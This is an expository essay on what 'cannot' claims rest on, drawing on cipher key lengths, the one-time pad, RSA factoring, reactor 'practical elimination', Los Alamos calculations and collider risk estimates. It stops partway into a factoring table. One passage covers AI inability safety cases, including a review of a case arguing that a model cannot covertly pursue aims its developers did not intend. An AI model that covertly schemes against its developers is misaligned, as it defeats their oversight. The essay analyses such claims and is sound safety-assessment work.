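# Kinds of "cannot" claims: physical impossibility, computational infeasibility, no known method and low frequency

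## What a "cannot" claim says and what it can rest on

A "cannot" claim states that a given agent, with given means and knowledge, will not be able to do a given thing within a given time. Safety arguments rely heavily on such claims. Cryptographers say that an eavesdropper cannot read a bank's transfers, nuclear engineers say that a certain chain of failures cannot release radioactive material, and AI developers say that a model cannot help an amateur attack a power grid. The grounds for these claims differ widely. A law of nature may rule the thing out, it may take too much computation, or nobody may have worked out how to do it. Sometimes nothing rules it out, and the speaker means only that it rarely happens.

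### What the sentence leaves out

"An attacker cannot read this message" leaves out most of what a security claim needs, such as who the attacker is and how long they have. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) estimated how long various attackers would need to read a message protected by the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in the 1970s. A DES key is a string of 56 ones and zeros, so there are 2^56 possible keys. An attacker with no better method tries the keys one by one and, on average, finds the right one after trying half of them. The estimates below are based on late 1995 prices.

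| Attacker | Budget | Average time to find a 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker using scavenged computer time | almost nothing | infeasible |
| Hacker with one programmable chip | $400 | 38 years |
| Small business | $10,000 | 556 days |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 19 days, or 3 hours with custom chips |
| Big company | $10 million | 13 hours, or 6 minutes with custom chips |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds with custom chips |

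Every row has the same cipher and message, but whether "an attacker cannot read it" is true depends on the attacker and the attacker's resources.

It also depends on how long the secret has to last. A money transfer needs protection only briefly, so 556 days of protection against the small business is ample. A company's strategic plan has to stay confidential for some years, and a medical record perhaps for the patient's lifetime.

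The claim also depends on what the attacker knows. Every figure in the table assumes that no shortcut exists. Blaze and colleagues admitted that cryptographers regard this assumption as rash, since nobody can prove by inspecting a cipher that it has none. The claim also depends on the task. The table covers finding a key by search, but the sentence was about reading a message, which a thief could do without any search by copying the key from a careless clerk.

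The last blank is confidence, the probability that the claim holds, which a customer would want to know. By July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation had built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested 92 billion keys a second. According to Microsoft's documentation page *Symmetric Key Length*, the machine decrypted a DES message in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the keys. Trying all of them would have taken about nine days. A promise that this machine would not find a given key within 56 hours would therefore hold about three times in four.

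With the blanks filled in, the claim has a general form: agent A, with means R and knowledge K, will not achieve task T before time t. Adding the confidence gives

P(A achieves T before t | R, K) ≤ ε,

where ε is the chance of being wrong that the speaker is prepared to accept.

Some fields routinely specify who a "cannot" claim applies to and what resources it assumes. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), evaluators rate an attack by the time it takes, the expertise and equipment it needs, and the attacker's knowledge of the device and access to it. They award points separately for finding the attack and for carrying it out, then add the two. The separation matters because later attackers may have a much easier time than the first. Once somebody has put a script on the internet, for instance, a card that was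 safe from amateurs may no longer be, even though the card has not changed.

### Lewis on "can"

In a 1976 paper on time travel, the American philosopher David Lewis proposed an account of why "can" and "cannot" shift in meaning. On this account, to say that something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and the context of the conversation determines which facts. An ape cannot speak Finnish, because the anatomy of its larynx and nervous system rules that out. Lewis's own anatomy did not rule it out, but he had never learned the language. Both "Lewis can speak Finnish" and "Lewis cannot speak Finnish" were therefore true, the first relative to his anatomy and the second relative to a wider set of facts that included his training.

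In this way, two people can disagree about "cannot" without disagreeing about any fact. Suppose one engineer says an attacker cannot read a DES message and another says an attacker can. Both may accept every number in the table above, but the first assumes the attacker's budget is fixed at $400, while the second lets it rise to $300 million. Further measurement won't settle their disagreement, because they need to decide whom the message has to be safe from. Lewis allowed speakers to choose the narrower or the wider set of facts, but they may not switch from one to the other in the middle of an argument.

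Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, points out that if "compatible" means logically compatible, the account fails on its own example, because speaking Finnish without having learned it involves no contradiction. The objection is sound, but the account seems easy to repair. The facts held fixed have to include what we know about how people acquire languages, and those regularities rule out speaking Finnish without having learned it.

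Garrett also reports a deeper complaint, by the philosopher James Van Cleve. A man menaced by a crocodile wants to know whether he can escape. On Lewis's theory, the only answer is that he can relative to some facts and cannot relative to others. A bank that asks whether its transfers are safe could make the same complaint. For practical purposes, though, some sets of facts are better than others. The man should count the facts that will still hold when the crocodile reaches him, and the bank should count only those that will hold for as long as its secrets matter. A promise of security for twenty years should therefore not treat the attacker's budget as fixed if the attacker can double it next year.

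### Four things to hold fixed

"Cannot" claims in this field fall into four kinds, depending on what the speaker holds fixed. In a physical-law claim, the speaker holds the laws of nature fixed, and the outcome would break one of them. In a cost claim, the speaker holds the attacker's budget fixed, and the best known method would exceed it. In a no-known-method claim, the speaker holds the state of knowledge fixed, and people have looked for a way and found none. In a low-frequency claim, the speaker holds the rate of the event fixed and judges it too rare to matter.

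Three of these kinds of "cannot" claim nest inside one another, as an example from *Ability and possibility* (Schwarz 2020) shows. Maisy wants to open a safe but does not know its ten-digit combination. No law of nature prevents her from opening it, since the right digits would work. She could try all ten billion combinations, but at ten seconds each the search would take about 1,600 years on average, so opening the safe that way is physically possible but infeasible. Dialling the right combination would take only ten seconds, but she does not know which one it is. In Schwarz's terms, Maisy can open the safe "effectively", because there is something she can do that would open it, but not "transparently", because she cannot open it just by deciding to.

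Anything an attacker has the resources to do is physically possible, but many physically possible tasks would take more resources than anyone has. There are also tasks that an attacker would have the resources for but that nobody knows how to do. In the safe example, 1,600 years is the time one method takes, and a burglar who learns to feel the mechanism through the dial may need an afternoon. Every claim that a task would take too many resources therefore also claims that the attacker has no method that takes fewer.

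Low frequency does not nest with the other kinds of "cannot", because calling an event rare concedes that it can happen. Someone who says that the sea will not come over a wall, because a flood of that height arrives once in ten thousand years, has conceded that the sea can come over the wall. Lewis's later notes on ability, *Outline of “Nihil Obstat”*, written in 2001 and published as Lewis (2020), help explain the difference. On this account, a person is able to do something if no obstacle stands in the way, and an obstacle is a cause of failure that would remain if things were slightly different. Lack of money or tools is an obstacle, although a person can sometimes remove it, for instance by saving up. Lewis was undecided about a combination lock, because we sometimes count ignorance of the number as an inability and sometimes do not. Bad luck is not an obstacle, so a footballer who misses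 a kick is still able to score. In the same way, a sea that has stayed below the wall for a century can still rise above it.

Repetition can make a rare event much more likely to happen at least once, but it cannot make an impossible event possible. Ten thousand attempts at a perpetual motion machine are no more promising than one. But if a flood has a one in ten thousand chance of coming over a given wall each year, the chance over fifty years is about half a per cent. For two hundred such walls, with independent floods, the chance that at least one is overtopped in those fifty years is about 63 per cent.

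Nuclear regulation distinguishes between the two ideas but uses one term for both. In a safety guide for new power plants, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asks designers to achieve the "practical elimination" of accidents that would lead to a large or early release of radioactive material. Designers can show either that such an accident "cannot, by the laws of nature, occur" or, with a high level of confidence, that it is extremely unlikely. The IAEA prefers the first but accepts the second when the first is not possible. This is usually the case, since the IAEA says that proofs of physical impossibility are limited to very specific cases. A member of the public who hears that engineers have "practically eliminated" an accident cannot tell from the phrase which of the two they have shown.

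We can sort "cannot" claims by what would have to change, in the world or in our knowledge, for them to become false. For a physical-law claim, our physics would have to be wrong, or the system would have to differ from its description. For a cost claim, the attacker would have to get richer or the attack cheaper. For a no-known-method claim, someone would have to have an idea, which may take almost no resources and which that person may keep secret. A low-frequency claim can become false without any change, given enough time. Many real claims could become false in more than one of these ways. "Nobody with $10,000 can read this DES message within a year" becomes false if chips get cheap enough or if someone finds a shortcut, because it combines a cost claim with a no-known-method claim.

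### Bits of security, safety cases and inability arguments

Cryptographers measure the strength of a scheme in bits of security. According to the glossary entry *security strength* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scheme has N bits of strength if breaking it takes 2^N operations. Each extra bit doubles the work, so ten extra bits multiply it by about a thousand. Maisy's lock has roughly 33 bits of security and DES has at most 56. According to one NIST definition, even 80 bits is no longer secure enough.

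A cipher's security level in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the work that the best known attack needs, so it depends on which attacks are known as well as on the cipher, and a better attack lowers it. When NIST drew up its criteria for ciphers meant to withstand quantum computers, it used broad categories of strength instead of precise numbers of bits, because someone may discover new quantum algorithms and nobody can predict well how fast or cheap future quantum computers will be. A single number would have concealed these uncertainties about attack methods and about the speed and cost of the computers.

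A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and cites a standard definition that requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Like the blanks in the general form, those words require anyone who calls a system safe to say where and for what use.

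In an AI safety case, an inability argument is the claim that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm. The British government's AI Security Institute observes in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that people make this argument implicitly whenever they use tests of a model's capabilities to show that it is safe. Its template for cyberattacks begins by specifying the agent and the task, which it does by naming a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. One example is a person without technical expertise who, with the model's help, finds and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.

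Other wordings are much less specific. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a claim that a system is not capable of causing serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". This covers every agent, with any means and any knowledge, and has no end date. Taken literally, it is as broad as a law of nature, but the evidence the paper lists for arguments of this type is inspecting mechanisms, evaluating alignment and having testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

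A published safety case can also leave key terms undefined. Google DeepMind has argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a three-month review of this argument by six outside reviewers, who found the main claim clear and the structure unusually explicit. But the case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to adopt their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and long-term memory or meant only the language model. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

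The reviewers also wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it, particularly because the developer is working to add some of the abilities that the model must lack for the argument to hold. These abilities, such as situational awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of its own circumstances), also make a product more useful.

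## Claims that rest on physical law

A claim that rests on physical law applies to everyone, however much they spend and however long they try, so there is no need to specify an attacker, a budget or a deadline. For example, nobody can buy a machine that gives out more energy than it takes in, now or in fifty years. A safety argument that really rests on physical law therefore needs no forecast of prices or of other people's ingenuity.

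### The law and the system

A claim that physical law makes an outcome impossible needs two premises: the law itself, and a statement that the system meets the conditions under which the law forbids that outcome. Conservation of energy rules out an isolated machine that does work forever. To conclude that a particular clock will stop unless somebody winds it, we also have to know that it gets no energy from outside. In the 1760s the London jeweller James Cox built a clock that nobody had to wind and advertised it as a perpetual motion machine. It ran on changes in air pressure, which moved a large quantity of mercury. A visitor who cited conservation of energy to argue that the clock would soon stop would have been wrong, because the clock got energy from outside.

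When a claim that rests on physical law fails, the error is nearly always in the description of the system. Even when physicists replace a law, the old one usually remains a good approximation in the range where people had tested it, as Newton's mechanics did after relativity. The description has no similar record of testing, because someone has to write a new one for each application and decide what the parts are, what flows in and what is small enough to ignore.

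Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, divide such arguments more finely, into theory, model and calculation. An astronomer working out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth takes a theory of gravity, builds a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies that seem to matter, and then calculates the result. Any of the three can be wrong. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

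Theories fail too. Ord and colleagues mention phlogiston and caloric, substances that scientists once used to explain burning and heat. Their other example, Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, is less clear-cut. In the nineteenth century Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. Ord and colleagues count this as a failure of theory because Kelvin left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody then knew about. But the law of heat conduction he used is still in the textbooks. His mistake was about the Earth, which had a source of heat missing from his description, and checking the conduction law would not have exposed it.

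### Counting through every key

Cryptographers sometimes support the length of a key with an argument from thermodynamics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit of information has a minimum energy cost. To erase a bit is to force a memory cell into a fixed state, say zero, whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the entropy of the memory falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T the machine therefore gives off heat of at least

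E = kT ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Suppose a machine looks for a key by counting through all possible values and overwrites only one bit for each. This assumption favors the attacker, since testing a key takes many more operations.

| Key length | Number of values | Least energy to count through them | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
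| 56 bits (DES) | 7 × 10^16 | 0.0002 J | far less than one heartbeat uses |
| 128 bits | 3 × 10^38 | 10^18 J | a little over half a day of world energy use |
| 256 bits | 1 × 10^77 | 3 × 10^56 J | nearly three trillion times what the Sun emits in its lifetime |

Cooling the machine would not make the 256-bit search feasible. At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation that fills space, the energy required falls by a factor of about 110, but the attacker would still need about 25 billion Suns. Refrigerating the machine below the temperature of its surroundings uses at least as much energy as it saves.

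So physics rules out searching through all the 256-bit keys in this way, but not all the 128-bit keys. The claim that nobody can search all the 128-bit keys rests on cost, because real chips are far less efficient than Landauer's limit and nobody could afford enough of them.

Even the result for 256 bits depends on the assumption that the machine erases at least one bit for every key. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can in principle carry out any computation without erasing anything, provided it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. Counting is reversible because each number determines the one before it. Landauer's limit therefore does not strictly rule out a reversible computer searching all the keys. The machine would have to be almost perfectly reversible, though, and nobody has built anything close to this. If it erased a single bit for every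 trillion keys, the search would still take the lifetime energy output of nearly three Suns.

Quantum computers weaken the argument in a different way, because they need not try the keys one at a time. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm finds one item among N in roughly √N steps, so a 256-bit key takes about 2^128 steps and a 128-bit key about 2^64. Thermodynamics does not rule out 2^128 steps, so only the amount of computation required protects the longer key. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can search an unstructured list in substantially fewer steps than Grover's, so faster algorithms for this kind of search cannot weaken the argument much further.

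The thermodynamic limit applies only to an attacker who searches through the possible keys. Consider a cipher that replaces every pair of letters with another pair according to a secret table. There are 676 pairs and about 2^5,400 possible tables, far more than the 2^256 keys in the 256-bit search. Yet someone with a long enough message can solve the cipher by hand by counting pairs, because pairs such as TH and HE are so common in English. The limit therefore protects a key only if no such shortcut exists, and for most ciphers in use, the only evidence of this is that nobody has found one.

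### A proof that covers every method

The one-time pad cipher avoids this difficulty. The pad is a string of random letters as long as the message, which sender and receiver share in advance. The sender numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each letter of the pad to the matching letter of the message, and subtracts 26 whenever the total exceeds 25. With the pad FQTC, the message SELL becomes XUEN.

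An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can try all 456,976 four-letter pads on XUEN. The pad FQTC gives SELL, QGTK gives HOLD, and every other four-letter string also appears exactly once. Because the sender chose the pad at random, the search gives no reason to prefer one result over another. The eavesdropper still knows only that the message has four letters, as they did before the search.

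Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, published the general proof in 1949. For every message m and every ciphertext c,

P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m),

which means that seeing the ciphertext does not change the probability of any message. Exactly one pad turns a given m into a given c, and all pads are equally probable, so c is equally probable whatever the message was. By Bayes' rule, an observation that is equally probable under every hypothesis is no evidence for any of them. The proof covers every method of attack on the ciphertext, including those that nobody has invented yet, because there is nothing in the ciphertext for a method to work on.

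The claim that a one-time pad cannot be broken rests on Shannon's theorem rather than a law of nature, but it too can fail when its assumptions don't hold. The theorem assumes that the pad is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. In 1942 Soviet printers issued thousands of pad pages twice, so some messages did not meet the last condition. When two messages share a pad, subtracting one ciphertext from the other cancels the pad and leaves the difference between the two messages, which is regular enough for a codebreaker to work on. American codebreakers in the project later called Venona used these duplicates to read at least parts of about 3,000 messages.

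### Practical elimination of reactor accidents

Engineers can sometimes design a system so that physical law rules out a particular accident. Nuclear regulators encourage this through the rule of "practical elimination", under which designers show that an accident is physically impossible or, failing that, extremely unlikely with high confidence. The IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024) applies the rule only to accidents whose consequences the plant could not reasonably mitigate.

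The IAEA accepts a claim that an accident is "impossible" only if the demonstration follows from the inherent characteristics of the reactor. The demonstration may not rely on operator actions or on active components, such as pumps that need power. Pumps fail and people make mistakes, each at some rate, so an argument that depends on them can at best show that the accident is rare. A claim that an accident is extremely unlikely also needs more than a low calculated probability. Designers who meet a frequency target must still do engineering analysis and add further reasonable protection.

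Boron dilution illustrates the rule. Many reactors have boron dissolved in their cooling water, which absorbs neutrons and restrains the chain reaction. If water with too little boron suddenly entered the core, power could surge enough to destroy the fuel. The IAEA accepts two ways of arguing that such a surge is physically impossible. The designer can show that the volume of unborated water that could enter is too small to cause it. Alternatively, the designer can show that, for every combination of power, pressure and temperature that could occur, the core has a sufficiently negative reactivity coefficient, which means that the chain reaction weakens as the core heats up.

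Both arguments hold for the plant as designed, but the one about volume would fail if somebody later connected a larger tank. The IAEA also describes a situation that the argument from an intact core does not cover. In some reactors the control rods melt at a lower temperature than the fuel, so in a severe accident they could slump out of place while the fuel was still standing. If operators then flooded the vessel with unborated water to cool it, the chain reaction could start again. The IAEA asks designers to show only that this sequence is extremely unlikely. The neutron physics is the same, but the core no longer has the shape that the argument for impossibility assumed.

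Whether an accident counts as impossible can also depend on the type of reactor. If a core melts under high pressure, it may spray molten fuel into the containment building and dangerously heat the air there. In a reactor with a single pressure vessel, designers add valves to release the pressure in time, so they can show only that the accident is extremely unlikely. A pressurised heavy water reactor holds its fuel in many separate tubes, which are bound to burst at high temperature and release the pressure before much of the core has melted. The IAEA therefore accepts that the accident is physically impossible in this type of reactor.

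### Two calculations at Los Alamos

One physical argument that held came from the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to react. Some physicists on the wartime bomb project had worried that an explosion might heat a region of air so much that the reaction would spread around the planet. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the summary of a 1946 report in which three of the project's scientists concluded that no self-propagating reaction was likely, whatever the temperature, because the hot air would always lose more energy as radiation than the reactions supplied.

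The three scientists lacked measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so they chose the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they came into contact at high energy, that each reaction released as much energy as the most productive type plausibly could, and that all of this energy stayed where it was released. Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature, though the ratio of losses to gains fell to only about 1.6 above 100 billion degrees. Heating a large enough ball of air to such temperatures would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, and the electrons in a fireball that large would have lost further energy to the light passing through it.

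The report still left open a remote possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and it called for further work because the argument was complex and its experimental basis poor. No later test in the atmosphere has ignited the air, including one of a bomb more than two thousand times as powerful as those of 1945. In 1979 two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a nuclear detonation under any circumstances. The oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and even then it would take an explosion of 20 million megatons to set them off.

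The failed forecast was for Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Other accounts put the forecast at 6 megatons or at 4 to 8. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

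The usual explanation is that the designers misjudged the bomb's fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. They knew that lithium-6 produces tritium, a good fusion fuel, when neutrons strike it. They are said to have assumed that lithium-7 would add little, but fast neutrons turn it into tritium as well. Ord and colleagues tell the story this way and treat it as a dramatic example of a model that was too narrow.

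Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that this explanation is false. Lithium-7 was poorly understood at the time. A Los Alamos paper that appeared on the day of the test gave a figure for one way in which it produces tritium, and by July the laboratory's estimate of the total was more than six times as high, close to the modern value. But when Bates, Chadwick and their Los Alamos colleagues simulated Bravo with modern codes, lithium-7 reactions did not contribute much to the yield. Livermore's own codes gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other deficiency in the original calculation, perhaps in the equations that describe how the bomb's materials behave under pressure, and they think the real reason may never be fully understood.

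The error at Bikini was in the description of the device, not in any law of nuclear physics. For seventy years many people, including some at Los Alamos, were confident they knew what the error was, but apparently they were mistaken.

The atmosphere calculation only had to show that losses exceeded gains, so the scientists could use the worst plausible value for anything they didn't know. The Bravo forecast, by contrast, was a best estimate, so an error in any important part of the model could make it wrong. An argument like the one about the atmosphere can be right despite considerable uncertainty, as long as the people making it know which parts are uncertain.

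### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues wrote their paper about risks for which scientists calculate a tiny probability of an enormous disaster. A calculation of this kind, they argue, gives the probability of the disaster on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

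In their example, a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand that the disaster happens. The possibility of a flaw therefore contributes a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
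|---|---|---|---|
| one in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | just over one in a million |
| one in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about one in 10 million |
| zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | one in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100 |

The row with zero is the physical-law claim. A sound argument from a law of nature leaves no risk, so any remaining risk comes from errors in the premises. The last row shows that the formula is unnecessary for ordinary risks, because the chance of a flaw hardly changes the total. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* illustrates the effect of a possible flaw with an election model that gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. Someone who knew nothing else about the election should still be much less confident than that, because the model might be bad.

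Error rates in other fields can help us judge whether one in a thousand is a fair guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues found that journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers. One statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of cases. Risk assessments in physics are probably checked more carefully, so these figures give only a rough idea of scale.

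Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

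The reasoning had a gap. Part of the evidence was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years and the Earth is still here. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Others had objected to the bound itself. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that the Brookhaven figures were not small given the stakes. With 6.5 billion people alive, a risk of 2 in a billion amounts to an expected 13 deaths a year.

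When a calculated risk is already close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it pushes the estimate up, because the true risk can be much higher but hardly any lower. Ord and colleagues accept that, for arguments in general, a flaw might just as well mean that the true risk is lower. They also do not treat every tiny probability as suspect, and they grant that we could not run lotteries if nobody could calculate chances below one in a million. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* describes a cruder habit, common among people who distrust their own models, of avoiding probabilities near 0 or 1 altogether.

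A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows what number to use for P(X | not A). A bad argument can have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the reasoning about colliders, their estimate was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. Similarly, a patent examiner who finds an arithmetic slip in the standard refutation of a perpetual motion machine still does not expect the machine to run, because much other evidence supports the conservation of energy. Where the law is that well tested and the system is familiar, P(X | not A) may be very small. This is harder to argue for an experiment that creates new conditions, where one would have to ask which other theories might be true and what they predict. *Small Theories and Large Risks* (Ćirković, 2012) discusses such cases, in which an improbable theory predicts a catastrophe with high probability.

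Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea how likely disaster is if the safety argument is flawed, but they think this ignorance counts against the experimenters. They apply the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, which critics feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. If society would tolerate an expected 1,000 deaths from the collider, and the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the risk of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They consider it too bold to assume this without a further argument. It seems right to demand such an argument from anyone who claims the experiment is safe, but the calculation gives no reason to think that the risk is actually as high as 0.15 per cent.

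Critics have also objected that, if no argument is infallible, the same reasoning might forbid even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects a dropped pencil with the end of the world, so holding on to it is as likely to be disastrous as letting go. They accept that their own paper could be wrong, but a reader who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it is wrong and that reports should be taken at face value should still raise a risk estimate of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

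The practical remedy is a second argument that does not share the premises of the first. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that the Large Hadron Collider would not make a black hole that destroys the Earth, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. First, several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and then those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and done their damage long ago. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

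*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. If each of the three arguments had a one in a thousand chance of a hidden flaw, and the flaws were independent, all three would fail together with a probability of one in a billion. To justify a figure as low as 10^-40, one would also have to be almost certain that the Earth would survive even if all three were wrong.

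## Claims that the cost is beyond the attacker's means

Searching all 2^128 keys of a modern cipher is physically possible, but nobody could pay for it. A cost claim holds while the attack costs comfortably more than the attacker can spend. The margin is the ratio of the attack's cost to the attacker's budget. Both change over the years, usually in the attacker's favor, so a cost claim needs a date.

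### Concrete security

Cryptographers make such claims precise with a definition called concrete security. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker who runs for time t succeeds with a probability above ε. For example, if a cipher has a 128-bit key and no weakness, an attacker who tests t keys finds the right one with probability t/2^128. With time measured in keys tested, the cipher is (t, t/2^128)-secure. Unlike the general form of a "cannot" claim, this definition doesn't mention the attacker's knowledge, so it covers every attacker with time t, including one who knows unpublished methods.

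Suppose a machine tests 10^18 keys a second, as fast as 11 million of the machines that the Electronic Frontier Foundation built to attack DES. A 128-bit key has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values, so trying them all would take 3.4 × 10^20 seconds. This is about 10^13 years, several hundred times the age of the universe. An attacker who gives up after a year has about one chance in ten trillion of finding the key. A machine a million times faster would still need about ten million years for the full search.

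Nobody can prove that no attacker with a given amount of resources can break the ciphers in everyday use, so cryptographers rely on the best attack they know. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, describes a security level as a tradeoff between the attacker's resources and chance of success, which papers often reduce to a ratio of the two. On that measure, an attack that takes 2^60 operations and works once in 2^20 attempts counts the same as one that takes 2^80 operations and always works. Bernstein calls a scheme broken only if a published attack requires too few resources, and warns repeatedly that the remaining schemes could be breakable too.

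The substitution matters because a known attack shows that breaking the scheme costs *at most* a certain amount, but the customer wants to know that it costs *at least* that amount.

### What changes the margin

The cost of an attack can fall in three ways. Hardware can get cheaper, someone can find an algorithm that needs fewer operations, or engineers can get more out of the algorithm and chips they already have by rewriting software, tuning the algorithm's settings or using idle machines. Cheaper hardware affects all ciphers in much the same way, so designers can plan for it by adding a few bits to the key. A better algorithm may appear without warning and make one cipher insecure without affecting the rest.

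The margin also shrinks if the attacker is richer or more patient than the designers supposed. An eavesdropper who cannot afford to decrypt traffic today can copy it and wait until decryption becomes affordable. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Has RSA-2048 been cracked With a Quantum Computer?* lists this strategy as "store now, decrypt later". Switching to a stronger cipher next year does not protect the copies already taken.

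### Factoring from 1977 to 2026

RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977, has the best public record of how a claim that an attack is beyond the attacker's means holds up over time. Each user publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the user's private key. Multiplying the primes is quick, but recovering them from the product takes much longer by any known method.

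In 1977 *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129. Rivest had estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. In April 1994 a team announced the factors of RSA-129, after some months of work on about 1,600 computers that volunteers had lent over the internet.

Much of the gap between the estimated quadrillions of years and the actual seventeen seems to have come from a mistake in the estimate. Kleinjung, Aoki and colleagues (2010), in *Factorization of a 768-bit RSA modulus*, date a faster method, by Richard Schroeppel, to about 1976. Its running time grows roughly as exp(√(ln n · ln ln n)), where n is the number to factor. For 125 digits, it needs about 3 × 10^17 operations, or 11,000 years at a million operations a second. Even without later progress in mathematics or hardware, that is less than a trillionth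 of the published estimate.

Schroeppel's method and its successors look for two numbers, x and y, whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by n. Then n divides (x − y)(x + y), and with luck x − y shares a factor with n. To factor 1633, for example, square some numbers just above its square root and subtract 1633:

- 41² − 1633 = 48 = 2^4 × 3
- 43² − 1633 = 216 = 2^3 × 3^3
- 45² − 1633 = 392 = 2^3 × 7^2

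None of these results is a square, but their product is 2016². So (41 × 43 × 45)² and 2016² leave the same remainder when divided by 1633. Before squaring, the two numbers leave remainders of 951 and 383. The difference, 568, shares the factor 71 with 1633, which is 23 × 71. The search for results that split into small primes is called sieving. Working out which of them to multiply together is called the matrix step, and for large numbers it is a huge linear algebra problem.

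The 1994 team used a version called the quadratic sieve. The number field sieve, which was newer, arranges the search so that the numbers to split are much smaller. Its running time grows roughly as

exp(1.92 (ln n)^(1/3) (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

*RSA-130 Falls to NFS* (Lenstra, 1996) announced that the new method had factored a number one digit longer than RSA-129. This took about a fifth as many instructions as factoring RSA-129, a reduction that faster chips cannot explain.

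| Number | Size | Date | Computing effort | What made the step possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 426 bits | April 1994 | 5,000 MIPS-years | better algorithm, volunteers' computers |
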